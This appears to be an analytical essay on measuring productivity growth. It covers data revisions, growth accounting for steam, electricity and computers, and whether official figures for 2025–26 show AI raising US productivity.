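| 2004 | 2.6% | 2.5% |

Better data would have prevented the underestimate of 1997, but would not have revealed the acceleration much earlier, since the estimate in the right-hand column rises by only 0.2 points between 1995 and 2000. The rule is slow by design, because most surprises in annual growth are temporary. If growth rose from 1.5% to 3% and stayed there without noise, the estimate would have risen by less than half that amount after five years and about 70% of it after ten. A faster rule would have reacted sooner, but Edge and colleagues found that the estimates from one with a weight of 22% fluctuated much more than the forecasts did.

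Estimated trends also change with hindsight, as later observations alter the estimates for earlier years. Two years of 3% growth after a long period of 1.5% could be a boom. If eight more years of 3% follow, the first two look like the start of a new trend, even if their figures have not been revised. Goto and colleagues find that hindsight is the largest source of changes in estimated trends. For labour productivity, the first published figure for a year removes about 16% of the initial error variance in that year's estimated trend. Later revisions to the figure remove another 14%, and data for the following years remove about 41%. For TFP, the shares are 6%, 9% and 42%.

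The same paper tracks the CBO's estimate of TFP growth in 1999. The estimate began at 1.3%, passed 2% in 2017 and reached 2.6–2.7% after revisions published in 2021, more than twenty years after the fact. The CBO estimates growth at potential output, with the business cycle removed, so its figure can change even when recorded TFP growth does not. For example, recorded growth for 2010 stayed close to 3%, while the CBO's estimate for that year fell from 1.2% to 0.6% and then rose to 3.0% in 2021.

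Much of the jump seems more likely to reflect a change in how the CBO separates trend from cycle than gradual learning about the 1990s. The 2021 estimates put trend TFP growth at around −0.5% in 2008 and 3.0% in 2010, and a trend should not swing that much in two years. The trend estimates from Goto and colleagues' own model change very little after five years, and they say the model offers little insight into such late changes.

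Their model also sometimes gave false alarms in real time. The estimated TFP trend fell around the recessions of 2001, 2008–09 and 2020, but estimates using the full history show no such falls. Van Norden found a similar problem in Canada, where strong evidence of a break in early 1999 lasted only until a benchmark revision of GDP in May 2002. In the 1990s, however, revisions to Canadian data more often produced evidence of a break than removed it.

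### What Greenspan relied on

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, argued in 1996 that productivity was improving faster than official statistics showed. *Fed Study Bolsters Greenspan's Optimistic Outlook on Economy* (Wessel, 1996) quotes a speech in which he asked, "why have our recent productivity data failed to register an improvement?" The Fed's interest-rate committee was then debating whether falling unemployment would soon push up inflation. If workers were becoming more productive, firms could pay higher wages without raising prices as much, and the Fed would have less reason to raise interest rates.

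Anderson and Kliesen (2012), in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, trace how the committee came to recognise the acceleration. Reports from individual firms came first. Policymakers, particularly Greenspan, then began to distrust the data and the forecasts, and revised figures eventually supported their doubts. In 2004 Greenspan listed some of the early signs, which Anderson and Kliesen quote in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth*: orders and backlogs for high-tech equipment, profits, and firms' expected returns on investment.

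If wages rise and prices do not, profit margins should shrink unless each hour of work produces more. Healthy margins alongside low inflation therefore suggested that productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed, although cheaper imports or materials could have had the same effect.

Greenspan also had Fed economists look for errors in the data. In *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs*, Slifman and Corrado (1996) broke the national figures down by sector. According to a Federal Reserve Board speech (2000), the sector figures were suspect because they showed productivity falling for many years in construction and in medical, legal and business services, which conflicted with everyday experience. But the national total may still be right, according to the same speech, because errors in measuring what industries buy from each other can move recorded output from one sector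 to another, making some sectors look too weak and others too strong.

Later data supported Greenspan, showing that growth in 1996 was more than three times the first estimate. Inflation also stayed low, and the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* reports that core inflation, which excludes food and energy, drifted down through 1996 and 1997 while unemployment fell to 4.7%. The paper also shows that the Fed did not rely heavily on the idea. It held off raising rates but did not cut them as inflation fell, so the inflation-adjusted interest rate rose to about 3% in 1997, close to its peak during the tightening of 1994–95.

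The American Prospect disputes the usual account of this success. If statisticians understated productivity growth, they also understated output growth, so faster productivity growth did not by itself mean the economy had more room to grow than the official figures implied. On this view, the real disagreement was about how low unemployment could go before inflation picked up. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the episode shows Greenspan measured trend growth better than anyone else. Low inflation was consistent with faster productivity growth but did not show how much faster it was.

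Anecdotes from firms can also mislead. Many people in 1995 believed downsizing was making companies more productive, yet Filardo cites a survey in which about two thirds of the firms that had downsized reported unchanged or lower productivity. People remember Greenspan's judgement because it turned out well, but one success is weak evidence of how often such judgements are right.

### Working rules

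The case supports several rules for judging a claim that growth has just changed:

- Compare growth before and after the supposed change within a single vintage. Setting the January 2000 figure for 1995–98 against the January 1999 figure for 1990–94 would give an acceleration of 1.1 points, more than double the 0.4 in the January 2000 data.
- Repeat the test on earlier vintages and with the last year of data removed. If the result depends on three quarters or on one revision, treat it as provisional.
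- Check where the period falls in the business cycle. A rise that survives a recession is much better evidence than one measured from the bottom of a recession to the middle of a boom.
- When someone claims that a method would have detected a change quickly, ask when the clock started, whether the test used the data of the time, and whether the method existed then.
- Do not treat unchanged professional forecasts as strong evidence that nothing has happened. In the 1990s they lagged a shift of one to one and a half points by about five years.
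- Use wages, profits, orders and reports from firms to decide what to investigate and which precautions to take while the productivity data are unclear. Prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, as the Fed's was when it left interest rates unchanged.

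## Tracing faster growth to a technology

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, an AI researcher, whether advanced AI would speed up economic growth. Karpathy said he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP and could not find them, because the technologies spread so slowly that their effects blended into "the same exponential". He expects AI to blend in too, with growth staying near 2% a year. Patel replied that growth has been steady only for the last two or three centuries. By his figures, the Industrial Revolution raised it from 0.2% to 2%, and AI could cause another such jump.

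Even if Karpathy is right that computers did not raise the long-run growth rate, they may have kept it from falling.

### Steady growth from a succession of technologies

Suppose an economy would grow by 1% a year without major new technologies, and that one arrives every twenty years. Each technology's contribution to annual growth rises steadily from zero to one percentage point over twenty years, then falls steadily back to zero over the next twenty. As one contribution falls, the next rises, so together they always add one point. Growth is 2% every year, and nobody could identify any of the technologies from a chart of GDP. But if one of them had never arrived, growth would have temporarily dipped to as low as 1%, and output would have ended up permanently 18% lower.

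Anyone can claim that a technology kept growth from slowing, even if the technology was useless. The claim becomes testable when there is a gap between two technologies, since growth should then slow. Some economists thought this had happened in Britain in the late nineteenth century, when steam was supposedly running out of uses and electricity had hardly begun. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, finds that any fall in steam's contribution to TFP growth was well below 0.1 percentage points a year, and that new steam engines added more to industrial productivity after 1870 than before. If British growth did slow, a fall in steam's contribution was not the reason. The claim that a technology kept growth from slowing therefore needs a separate estimate of what that technology contributed.

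### How growth accounting works

Economists usually get that estimate from growth accounting, which splits growth into the parts due to each input and to TFP. For a single technology, they add three terms:

contribution to productivity growth = (share of income earned by the new equipment × growth of that equipment per hour worked) + (producers' sales as a share of GDP × TFP growth among the producers) + spillovers

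The first term covers firms that use the technology. It relies on the assumption that firms keep buying equipment until the last machine adds only as much as it costs. If computers account for 5% of all income, 10% more computers should raise output by about 0.5%. The second term covers the industry that makes the equipment, which is getting better at making it. Spillovers are gains that nobody pays for, as when a factory owner copies a better layout from a competitor.

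For example, if income from a new kind of machine is 4% of national income and the number of machines per hour worked grows by 15% a year, this growth adds 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth. If the companies that make the machines have sales equal to 2% of GDP and TFP growth of 10%, they add another 0.2 points. With 0.1 points from spillovers, the total is 0.9. In an economy with productivity growth of 2%, the machines account for 45% of it.

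The same arithmetic explains much of the delay before a technology affects growth. When the machines earned 0.2% of income, 15% growth in their number added only 0.03 percentage points to economic growth. If their share of income rises by 8% a year, it takes 39 years to grow from 0.2% to 4%.

Old technologies often lack a direct measure of the producers' TFP, so Crafts uses falling costs instead. One horsepower of steam cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. With about 9.7 million horsepower in use, the lower cost saved about £38 million a year, or 1.8% of British GDP. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

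### Steam, electricity and information technology

The estimates for information technology in this table come from an update by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, which Crafts reproduces. Those for electricity come from Crafts's *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001). The electricity estimates are contributions to growth in total output, while the other estimates are contributions to growth in labour productivity.

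| Technology | Period | Points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760 to 1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800 to 1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830 to 1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850 to 1870 | 0.41 |
| | 1870 to 1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, US | 1899 to 1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919 to 1929 | 0.98 |
| Information technology, US | 1974 to 1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991 to 1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996 to 2001 | 1.79 |

Steam did very little for growth during the Industrial Revolution. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but sixty years later steam supplied no more power in Britain than water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Steam's contribution to growth peaked 80 to 100 years after the patent, when over half of it came from railways.

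Technology can accelerate growth even when no single technology has an effect large enough to find in the data. British growth rose from 0.6% a year in 1760–80 to 1.7% in 1780–1831 and 2.4% in 1831–73. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, concludes that technological change as a whole, including the equipment that embodied it, accounts for the entire acceleration in labour productivity. This supports Patel, who told Karpathy that nobody looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would have found one key invention, even though growth had sped up.

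The economist Paul David dates electricity's largest effect on US growth to the 1920s, about forty years after the first commercial power stations. The size of that effect is much less certain. Spillovers account for 0.7 of the 0.98 points in the table, an estimate Crafts derives from David's work with Gavin Wright on factories that switched to electric motors. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) repeats the exercise with better data on more industries and puts the spillovers at only 0.16 points. Its estimate of electricity's whole contribution to TFP growth in the 1920s is 0.23 points, down from 0.75. Using that figure reduces the table's 0.98 to a little under 0.5.

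Robert Gordon estimates that US TFP grew 0.46% a year in 1890–1920, 1.89% in 1920–70 and 0.64% in 1970–2014. He credits the faster growth of 1920–70 to four groups of "great inventions": electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communication and entertainment. Despite these large changes in TFP growth, US GDP per head looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Bakker and colleagues calculated how much the four groups contributed, which Gordon had not done. They find that the groups account directly for just under 40% of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. That share includes wholesale and retail trade, because Gordon treats supermarkets as an offshoot of the car. Without trade, it is 21%. The three industries that added most to TFP growth were trade, railways and farming, which suggests that the growth had a more general cause than a few inventions.

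*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel 2000) originally credited computers with about two thirds of the rise in productivity growth from the early to the late 1990s. In Oliner and Sichel's later figures, information technology's contribution rises by 0.92 percentage points and productivity growth by 0.89, so the technology accounts for the whole increase. *Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh 2000) estimates the level of the contribution at 1.07 points for 1995–98, which is lower than Oliner and Sichel's estimate. It uses a broader measure of income that includes the services people get from their own cars and appliances, so computers earn a smaller share of it.

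The comparison with steam and electricity slightly favors computers, because US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done this for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to the computer figures. Even without it, information technology contributed more to growth in 1974–90 than steam did at its peak.

Karpathy is therefore right about computers if the series is a century of GDP, but wrong if it is US productivity in the late 1990s. That boom later faded, and growth accounting, which had explained it fairly well, was little help in predicting what came next. After the technology crash of 2000, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh found that information technology had become less important to growth, but they still projected productivity growth of about 2.4% a year for the next decade. Productivity grew 1.5% a year in the business cycle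 from 2007 to 2019.

### How the peaks compare with ordinary fluctuations

US productivity growth typically differs from its average by about 2 percentage points in a given year, which is more than information technology contributed even at its peak. The next table applies the earlier rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a lasting rise in growth. It assumes fluctuations of 2 points throughout, which is only a guess for Victorian Britain.

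| Contribution at its peak | Length of the peak period | Years needed to detect a rise of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, 0.41 points | 20 years | 148 |
| Electricity, higher estimate, 0.98 points | 10 years | 26 |
| Electricity, lower estimate, 0.46 points | 10 years | 117 |
| Information technology, rise since 1991–95, 0.92 points | 6 years | 29 |

In every case, the peak had passed long before a test on the aggregate series could have reliably detected it. Finding no trace of these technologies in GDP is weak evidence that they didn't matter, because that result is likely even if they did.

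Patel expects AI to differ from earlier technologies because it could replace workers rather than make them more productive. He calls it "labor itself" and says a country with billions of extra capable workers would grow much faster. In growth accounting, AI would differ in the share of income it earns. Information technology capital earned only about 6% of US business income even in 1996–2001. Karpathy guesses that work people could do from home makes up 10–20% of the economy. If AI systems earned 15% of income doing such work, and the amount of work they did grew by 20% a year, they would add 3 points to annual growth, enough to detect in about three years. Their share of income might fall, though, because adding many AI workers could reduce what each one earns.

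Karpathy answers that computers already took over a lot of human work, and growth did not change. He expects AI to do some jobs well, fail at others and spread gradually. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on the interview, calls this position indefensible, partly because the question assumed AI that really can replace people and Karpathy denies that premise. This criticism seems right. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, similarly distinguishes AI as another general-purpose technology, with gradual effects, from AI as a "revolutionary technology". The history of computers is good evidence about the first kind but much weaker evidence about the second.

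Patel cites Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by 10% or more a year for decades, largely by adopting methods that already existed elsewhere. Their growth shows that an economy can absorb change at that speed, but not that the world's leading economies could invent things fast enough to sustain it.

### Why adoption took decades

Early steam engines were expensive to run. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour. Watt's engine burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2. Water power was the better option for most factory owners until the 1840s, when high-pressure boilers became safe and cheap enough for textile mills. But water power tied factories to places with the right terrain and climate, a drawback that Rosenberg and Trajtenberg emphasise in *A General Purpose Technology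 at Work*.

Steam power was harder to use on ships, because coal took up space that could have carried cargo. In 1870 a steamship could profitably travel only about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s engines needed so much less coal that steamships could sail profitably from Britain to the Far East.

Existing factory buildings were the main obstacle to benefiting from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners who first switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Owners could then place machines in the order that suited the work and use lighter, single-story factories, where materials were easier to move. But this required redesigning the factory or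 building a new one, and few owners would scrap a working building to do so.

According to the IMF, the equivalent for computers is reorganising a firm's administration. The cost of this reorganisation also holds down measured productivity for a while, as in the J-curve.

Making a technology reliable can take just as long. Karpathy had a flawless ride in a self-driving car in about 2014, and more than a decade later he still considered the technology far from finished. In his experience, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. An impressive demonstration is therefore weak evidence of when a product will be good enough to spread, at least where mistakes have serious consequences.

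The delay was 80 years or more for steam, 40 for electricity and less for computers, whose effect Crafts thinks came quite fast. Three cases are weak evidence that delays are getting shorter, and the length of each delay depends on when one starts counting. Mines were using steam engines well before Watt's patent, so steam's delay could be much longer than 80 years.

### What growth accounting leaves out

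Growth accounting measures what a technology contributed to growth, not how much slower growth would have been without it. If nobody had invented railways, investors would have put their money into something else, perhaps canals. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that these other investments would have earned the normal return, so only the TFP gains count as extra growth. On that view, steam's peak contribution falls from 0.41 percentage points to 0.21, and information technology's falls from 1.79 to 0.77.

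Fogel's adjustment probably goes too far in most cases, since the return on canals would have fallen as investors built more of them. It can even go in the wrong direction, because a railway may lead people to build warehouses and hotels they otherwise wouldn't have, and growth accounting credits the contribution of those buildings to other capital. Crafts says a proper answer would need a complex model of the economy without the technology, but does not attempt one.

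Spillovers are the weakest part of the calculation because they have no price. Economists look for them in the TFP growth that remains after accounting for the technology's producers, but this remainder also includes unrelated improvements. In figures from 2001, US TFP growth outside information technology production was 0.6 percentage points higher in the late 1990s than in 1974–95. Many economists took part of this rise as a sign of spillovers from computers. In the 2002 update, which adds the recession year of 2001 and attributes more of the gains to the technology's producers, the rise is only about 0.1 percentage points.

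Growth accounting also cannot separate causes from symptoms. If interest rates fell, firms bought many computers, and the resulting boom raised productivity by keeping staff and machines busier, the calculation would show a large contribution from computers, even though lower interest rates started the boom. Jorgenson and Stiroh describe sceptics who, in 2000, attributed the strong US economy to some kind of temporary good luck. Over longer periods, the characteristics of a society may drive both its adoption of technology and its growth. Bakker and colleagues attribute the broad US growth of the early twentieth century to education, research and strong competition, which helped firms make good use of whatever technology was available.

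### Comparing industries, firms and countries

Comparing adopters of a technology with non-adopters gives better evidence of cause. A recession or a fall in interest rates affects all industries to some extent, so it is less likely to explain why growth sped up the most among the technology's heaviest users.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether TFP growth increased most in the manufacturing industries that added the most electric motor power per hour worked. They found this pattern in the 1920s but not in the 1930s. They then tested a wider group of equipment for the 1930s, including vehicles. They found a link within manufacturing, but it disappeared when they included the rest of the economy. Manufacturing produced only about a quarter of output, so results from factories alone are a poor guide to the whole economy.

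Studies of computers also gave mixed results at first. Kevin Stiroh could not rule out that computers had no effect on TFP across US industries in 1974–91. His later paper, *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2001), found that the industries that used information technology most intensively were contributing a disproportionate share of productivity growth. Studies of individual firms found that the gains often came some years after firms bought computers, once they had reorganised their work.

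Comparing countries helps to separate the effects of a technology from the effects of how people use it. By the 1930s, German and American manufacturers used similar techniques in industries such as chemicals and machine tools. Yet output per hour in German manufacturing as a whole fell from 60% of the American level in 1909 to 45% in 1936, so access to the same technology was clearly not enough to close the gap.

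All these comparisons have a problem with selection, because industries that are already growing tend to buy more new equipment. A researcher can reduce it by finding adopters who had an unrelated reason to adopt, such as mill owners in flat country who could not use water power. Even a perfect comparison, however, measures only the gap between adopters and everyone else. Take two industries of equal size, one of which adopts a new technology and then grows 2 points faster than the other. At least three different stories fit:

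| Effect on the adopter's growth | Effect on the other industry's growth | Effect on the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| +2 points | None | +1 point |
| +3 points | +1 point | +2 points |
| +1 point | −1 point | None |

In the second row, the adopter's products become cheaper or better, and the other industry benefits from using them. In the third, the adopter takes customers and good staff from the other industry. The measured gap is 2 points in every row, so a researcher can't use it to estimate the effect on the economy without assuming something about the industry that did not adopt the technology.

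The estimate of 0.7 points of spillovers from electricity assumes that there were none outside manufacturing. David and Wright's comparison implied that electric motors added 2.4 points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s, and Crafts multiplied this by manufacturing's share of the economy, roughly 30%. The result is too low if electricity also changed how offices worked. Crafts thinks this is possible and says nobody had seriously studied it. If electrified factories grew more productive partly by hiring the best workers away from other employers, the result is too high.

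## Testing the claim that AI has raised US productivity growth

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the productivity J-curve, wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect on US productivity was finally visible. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade. According to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Brynjolfsson thought the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve.

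AI has accelerated growth in this way only if productivity growth rose by about 1.3 percentage points, the rise lasts, and AI caused it. Brynjolfsson was cautious about whether the rise would last, and said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth. His evidence that AI was the cause consisted of the timing and a small group of "power users" who had automated whole workflows with AI agents. The same week, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

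### The official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first estimate of productivity growth for 2025, 2.2%, on 5 March. Reuters (2026) reported on 24 March that the bureau had cut fourth-quarter growth from an annual rate of 2.8% to 1.8%, leaving growth for 2025 at 2.1%. Brynjolfsson's higher figure may partly reflect a different definition. The official figure compares the average for 2025 with the average for 2024. Comparing the fourth quarters of the two years gives 2.5%, down from the bureau's first estimate of 2.8%.

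The figures published on 5 March also show growth in earlier years.

| Year | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 2022 | 2.5% | 4.0% | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

Productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024. Average growth also depends heavily on the starting year. It was 2.4% a year over 2023–25, but only 1.4% over 2022–25. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which is a good reason to start in 2023, but productivity had just fallen, and some of the growth that followed was probably a rebound.

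The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*). On 8 December it raised that figure to 2.4%, mainly because output had grown faster than it first estimated. Mutikani (2026) notes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that an upgrade to GDP growth, from 3.4% to 4.3%, had signalled the change.

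Most of the year's productivity growth came at the end. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the second quarter and 4.9% in the third, which implies an average of only about 1.3% in the two quarters before those. Growth had been just as strong in the third quarter of 2025, at 5.2%, but fell to 1.8% in the next quarter.

The same release shows that productivity rose 5.0% in non-financial corporations and fell 0.1% in manufacturing over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The corporate figure measures output from firms' costs and incomes, and profits per unit of output had risen by almost 19%. The broader business figure of 2.4% is the better test of a claim about the whole economy, and it is close to the average since 1947.

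### What the payroll revision changed

Brynjolfsson's argument drew on a revision to employment estimates. Once a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its monthly survey of employers using a much fuller count of jobs. In February 2026, the correction cut estimated job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If output stays the same, a lower count of jobs and hours means higher productivity.

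In its March release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged. The revisions raised estimated productivity growth in 2024 from 2.8% to 3.0%, and annualised growth in the third quarter of 2025 from the 4.9% reported in January to 5.2%. The lower hours and the new fourth-quarter figure together raised average growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

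The jobs revision was too small to explain much of the claimed acceleration. It lowered the job count by about 400,000 out of roughly 160 million, or 0.25%, so it could account for about a quarter of a percentage point of the 1.3-point rise. The rest had to come from output growing solidly while firms hired few people, a pattern already visible before the revision.

Output figures are also revised, usually later. When Brynjolfsson wrote, forecasters expected GDP to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated business output growth in that quarter at 2.6%, and soon cut its estimate of productivity growth by a percentage point. The Bureau of Economic Analysis then revised the national accounts on 30 September, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has used the new figures since its November release. The table above uses data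 from before that revision, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2026 figures.

Labor productivity is output per hour worked, so it rises when output grows strongly and hours grow little. Mutikani writes that the surge in productivity could explain why firms added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026 while GDP grew strongly. But the productivity figure already reflects the slow growth in hours, so counting weak hiring as separate evidence of a productivity boom would use the same fact twice.

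### Has the trend changed?

If trend growth were still 1.4%, the usual fluctuations of about 2 points would produce growth of 2.7% or more in about one year in four, and growth of at least the official 2.1% in over one year in three. By the earlier rule of thumb, a lasting rise of 1.3 points would take about 15 years to detect reliably.

Regime-switching models, which estimate the probability that the economy is in a high-growth regime, can respond sooner. In January 2025 the Cleveland Fed put that probability at 41%, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. Its model has trend growth of 1.3% in the low-growth regime and 3.0% in the high-growth regime. Productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6% in the last three quarters of 2023, yet with the data available in August 2024 the model still indicated low growth.

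The probability rose mainly because a revision of the national accounts in September 2024 raised estimates of past growth. The revision added 0.21 percentage points to annual productivity growth since late 2019. It added even more to growth in consumption per hour worked (0.28 points) and hourly pay (0.35 points), which the model also uses. In 2021, the model had also indicated faster growth, but this proved to be an effect of the pandemic.

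The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts the probability of high growth at the end of 2025 at 57% using labour productivity and 21% using TFP. The 57% is not an update of the Cleveland Fed's 41%, because the San Francisco model uses one series at a time, while the Cleveland model combines productivity with pay and consumption.

Neither probability is high enough to settle the question, but the San Francisco Fed finds some encouragement in a comparison with the 1990s. It reran the model on data ending in 1997, when the computer boom was under way. Both probabilities were rising then, and labour productivity gave the more optimistic result, much as in 2025. However, this comparison relies on a single episode, chosen because a boom followed, and Kahn and Rich's similar model gave false alarms in 1986 and 1992.

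The pay data are less encouraging. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, while productivity rose 2.4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts workers' share of output at 52.7%, the lowest since its series began in 1947. A model like the Cleveland Fed's is built on the assumption that pay and productivity grow together in the long run, so slow pay growth counts as evidence against a lasting rise in productivity. AI could break that link by shifting income from workers to the owners of software and equipment. Productivity might then accelerate while pay growth stayed weak, and the model would be slow to detect the change.

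### Why labour productivity and TFP diverge

The San Francisco Fed's explanation is capital deepening, an increase in the equipment and software available to each worker. Capital deepening raises output per hour but not TFP. On this view, AI investment has given workers better tools, but the economy does not yet produce much more from a given amount of labour and capital.

Official growth accounts allow a rough check. The figures for labour productivity and TFP below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), and the last row is the difference between the two.

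| Average annual growth | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| TFP | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Due to more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce | 0.9 points | 1.2 points | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |

Since 2019, labour productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for 0.4 points of that difference. That contribution is larger than we would expect if capital deepening explained the acceleration. But TFP growth almost halved in 2025, the year of Brynjolfsson's claim.

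Growth in capital did not speed up in 2025 either, despite the boom in data centres. The total amount of capital in use grew by 2.7%, about the same rate as in the previous four years. This estimate is preliminary and uses 6 broad types of asset instead of the usual 90, so it could miss a shift towards AI equipment.

Unlike the official series, the San Francisco Fed's TFP series also adjusts for changes in how hard firms work their staff and machines. If firms were unusually busy in 2025, that adjustment would lower the bank's TFP figure without affecting labour productivity. Some of the gap between the two probabilities could therefore come from the business cycle.

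### Building data centres and using AI

A boom in building data centres can raise measured productivity even if nobody has yet used AI to do better work. The newsletter article *Productivity Bite* points out that data centres have driven a significant part of recent US growth and that this investment needs relatively little labour.

Suppose 1% of all working hours go into building and equipping data centres and produce $240 an hour, while all other work produces $80. Average output is $81.60 an hour. If the share of hours going to data centres rises to 1.5%, the average rises to $82.40, an increase of about 1%, although neither kind of work has become more productive. Growth from this source stops when the share stops rising, and it reverses if the boom ends. Imported chips don't add to GDP when a company buys them, because GDP subtracts imports, so total spending on data centres overstates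 the effect.

A finished data centre raises labour productivity in a second way, by giving the people who run it more capital to work with. If the data centre earns only a normal return, TFP doesn't change. Using AI raises TFP when, for example, it lets an insurer handle more claims with the same staff and equipment. TFP is therefore better than labour productivity for separating the effect of using AI from that of the building boom.

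Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, find that investment in data centres has climbed sharply and will probably keep rising. This investment has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and these increases, together with higher software prices, have been enough to raise overall inflation. Some of the extra spending therefore reflects higher prices and adds nothing to real output.

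The same paper finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so much of the unrecorded spending that causes the J-curve's dip probably lies ahead. That makes 2025 seem early for gains from AI investment to show up in measured productivity.

Brynjolfsson thinks strong labour productivity shows that the investment phase is ending, while the San Francisco Fed thinks it may show that an investment boom is in its early stages. Total factor productivity (TFP) distinguishes between these views better, because when earlier investments produce their returns, output rises from the same recorded inputs. TFP growth slowed in 2025, which favours the bank's view.

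### Which industries account for the gain

If AI were the main cause, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), written for the Kansas City Fed, examines this. It finds that productivity growth rose from 1.2% a year in 2010–19 to about 2.5% a year from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025.

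A few industries produced most of the gain. Retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate contributed the most in both periods, and their contributions nearly doubled on average. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries from the lowest contribution to the highest and added up the contributions in that order. In the later period, the total stayed below zero until they had included about 64% of the economy, so all the net growth came from the remaining 36%.

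They then compared industries using a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they use AI. From late 2023 to mid-2025, productivity grew about 2 points faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 points higher. Differences in AI use accounted for 19% of the variation between industries in productivity growth. But AI use explained less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution had risen since 2010–19. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information sector, which reports more AI use.

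A better test than either comparison would relate AI use to the change in each industry's own growth rate. The first comparison uses only recent growth, so industries that were growing fast long before generative AI can create a link between AI use and growth even if AI had no effect. The second uses changes in each industry's contribution, which depends on its size as well as its growth, so a large gain in a small industry has little effect on the result.

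The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% for the whole economy. The sector's growth had already averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so comparing it with the whole economy could overstate the effect of AI.

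The extra growth was thus about 6 percentage points. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers but produces far more per worker than average. If it accounts for about 6% of output, the extra growth would add almost 0.4 points to national productivity growth. That would be an important contribution, although one year is a short period and growth in a single sector is volatile.

There are other possible causes. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, whom Ma quotes, attributes earlier job cuts in information and communication technology to overhiring during the pandemic. Because the cuts continued while output boomed, Brown concludes that AI is making a large contribution. But the sector also sells computing to AI companies, and data centres need few staff, so its output per worker could rise even if AI had not improved anyone's work.

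Industry data for 2025 show no broad improvement. Targeted News Service carried a Bureau of Labor Statistics report that TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries that year, led by wholesale trade. In Çakır Melek and Miller's data, wholesale trade added to labour productivity growth before the pandemic but subtracted from it after 2022. TFP and labour productivity are different measures, but such reversals are a reason not to base an explanation on one year's leading industry.

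### Did the pickup begin before generative AI?

Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth has been small so far, though they expect large and lasting effects later. They think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that were at work before generative AI spread. In early 2025, the Cleveland Fed had also judged that generative AI was too new to have mattered much. It mentioned remote work, a rise in new businesses and the easing of supply problems after the pandemic as other possible causes.

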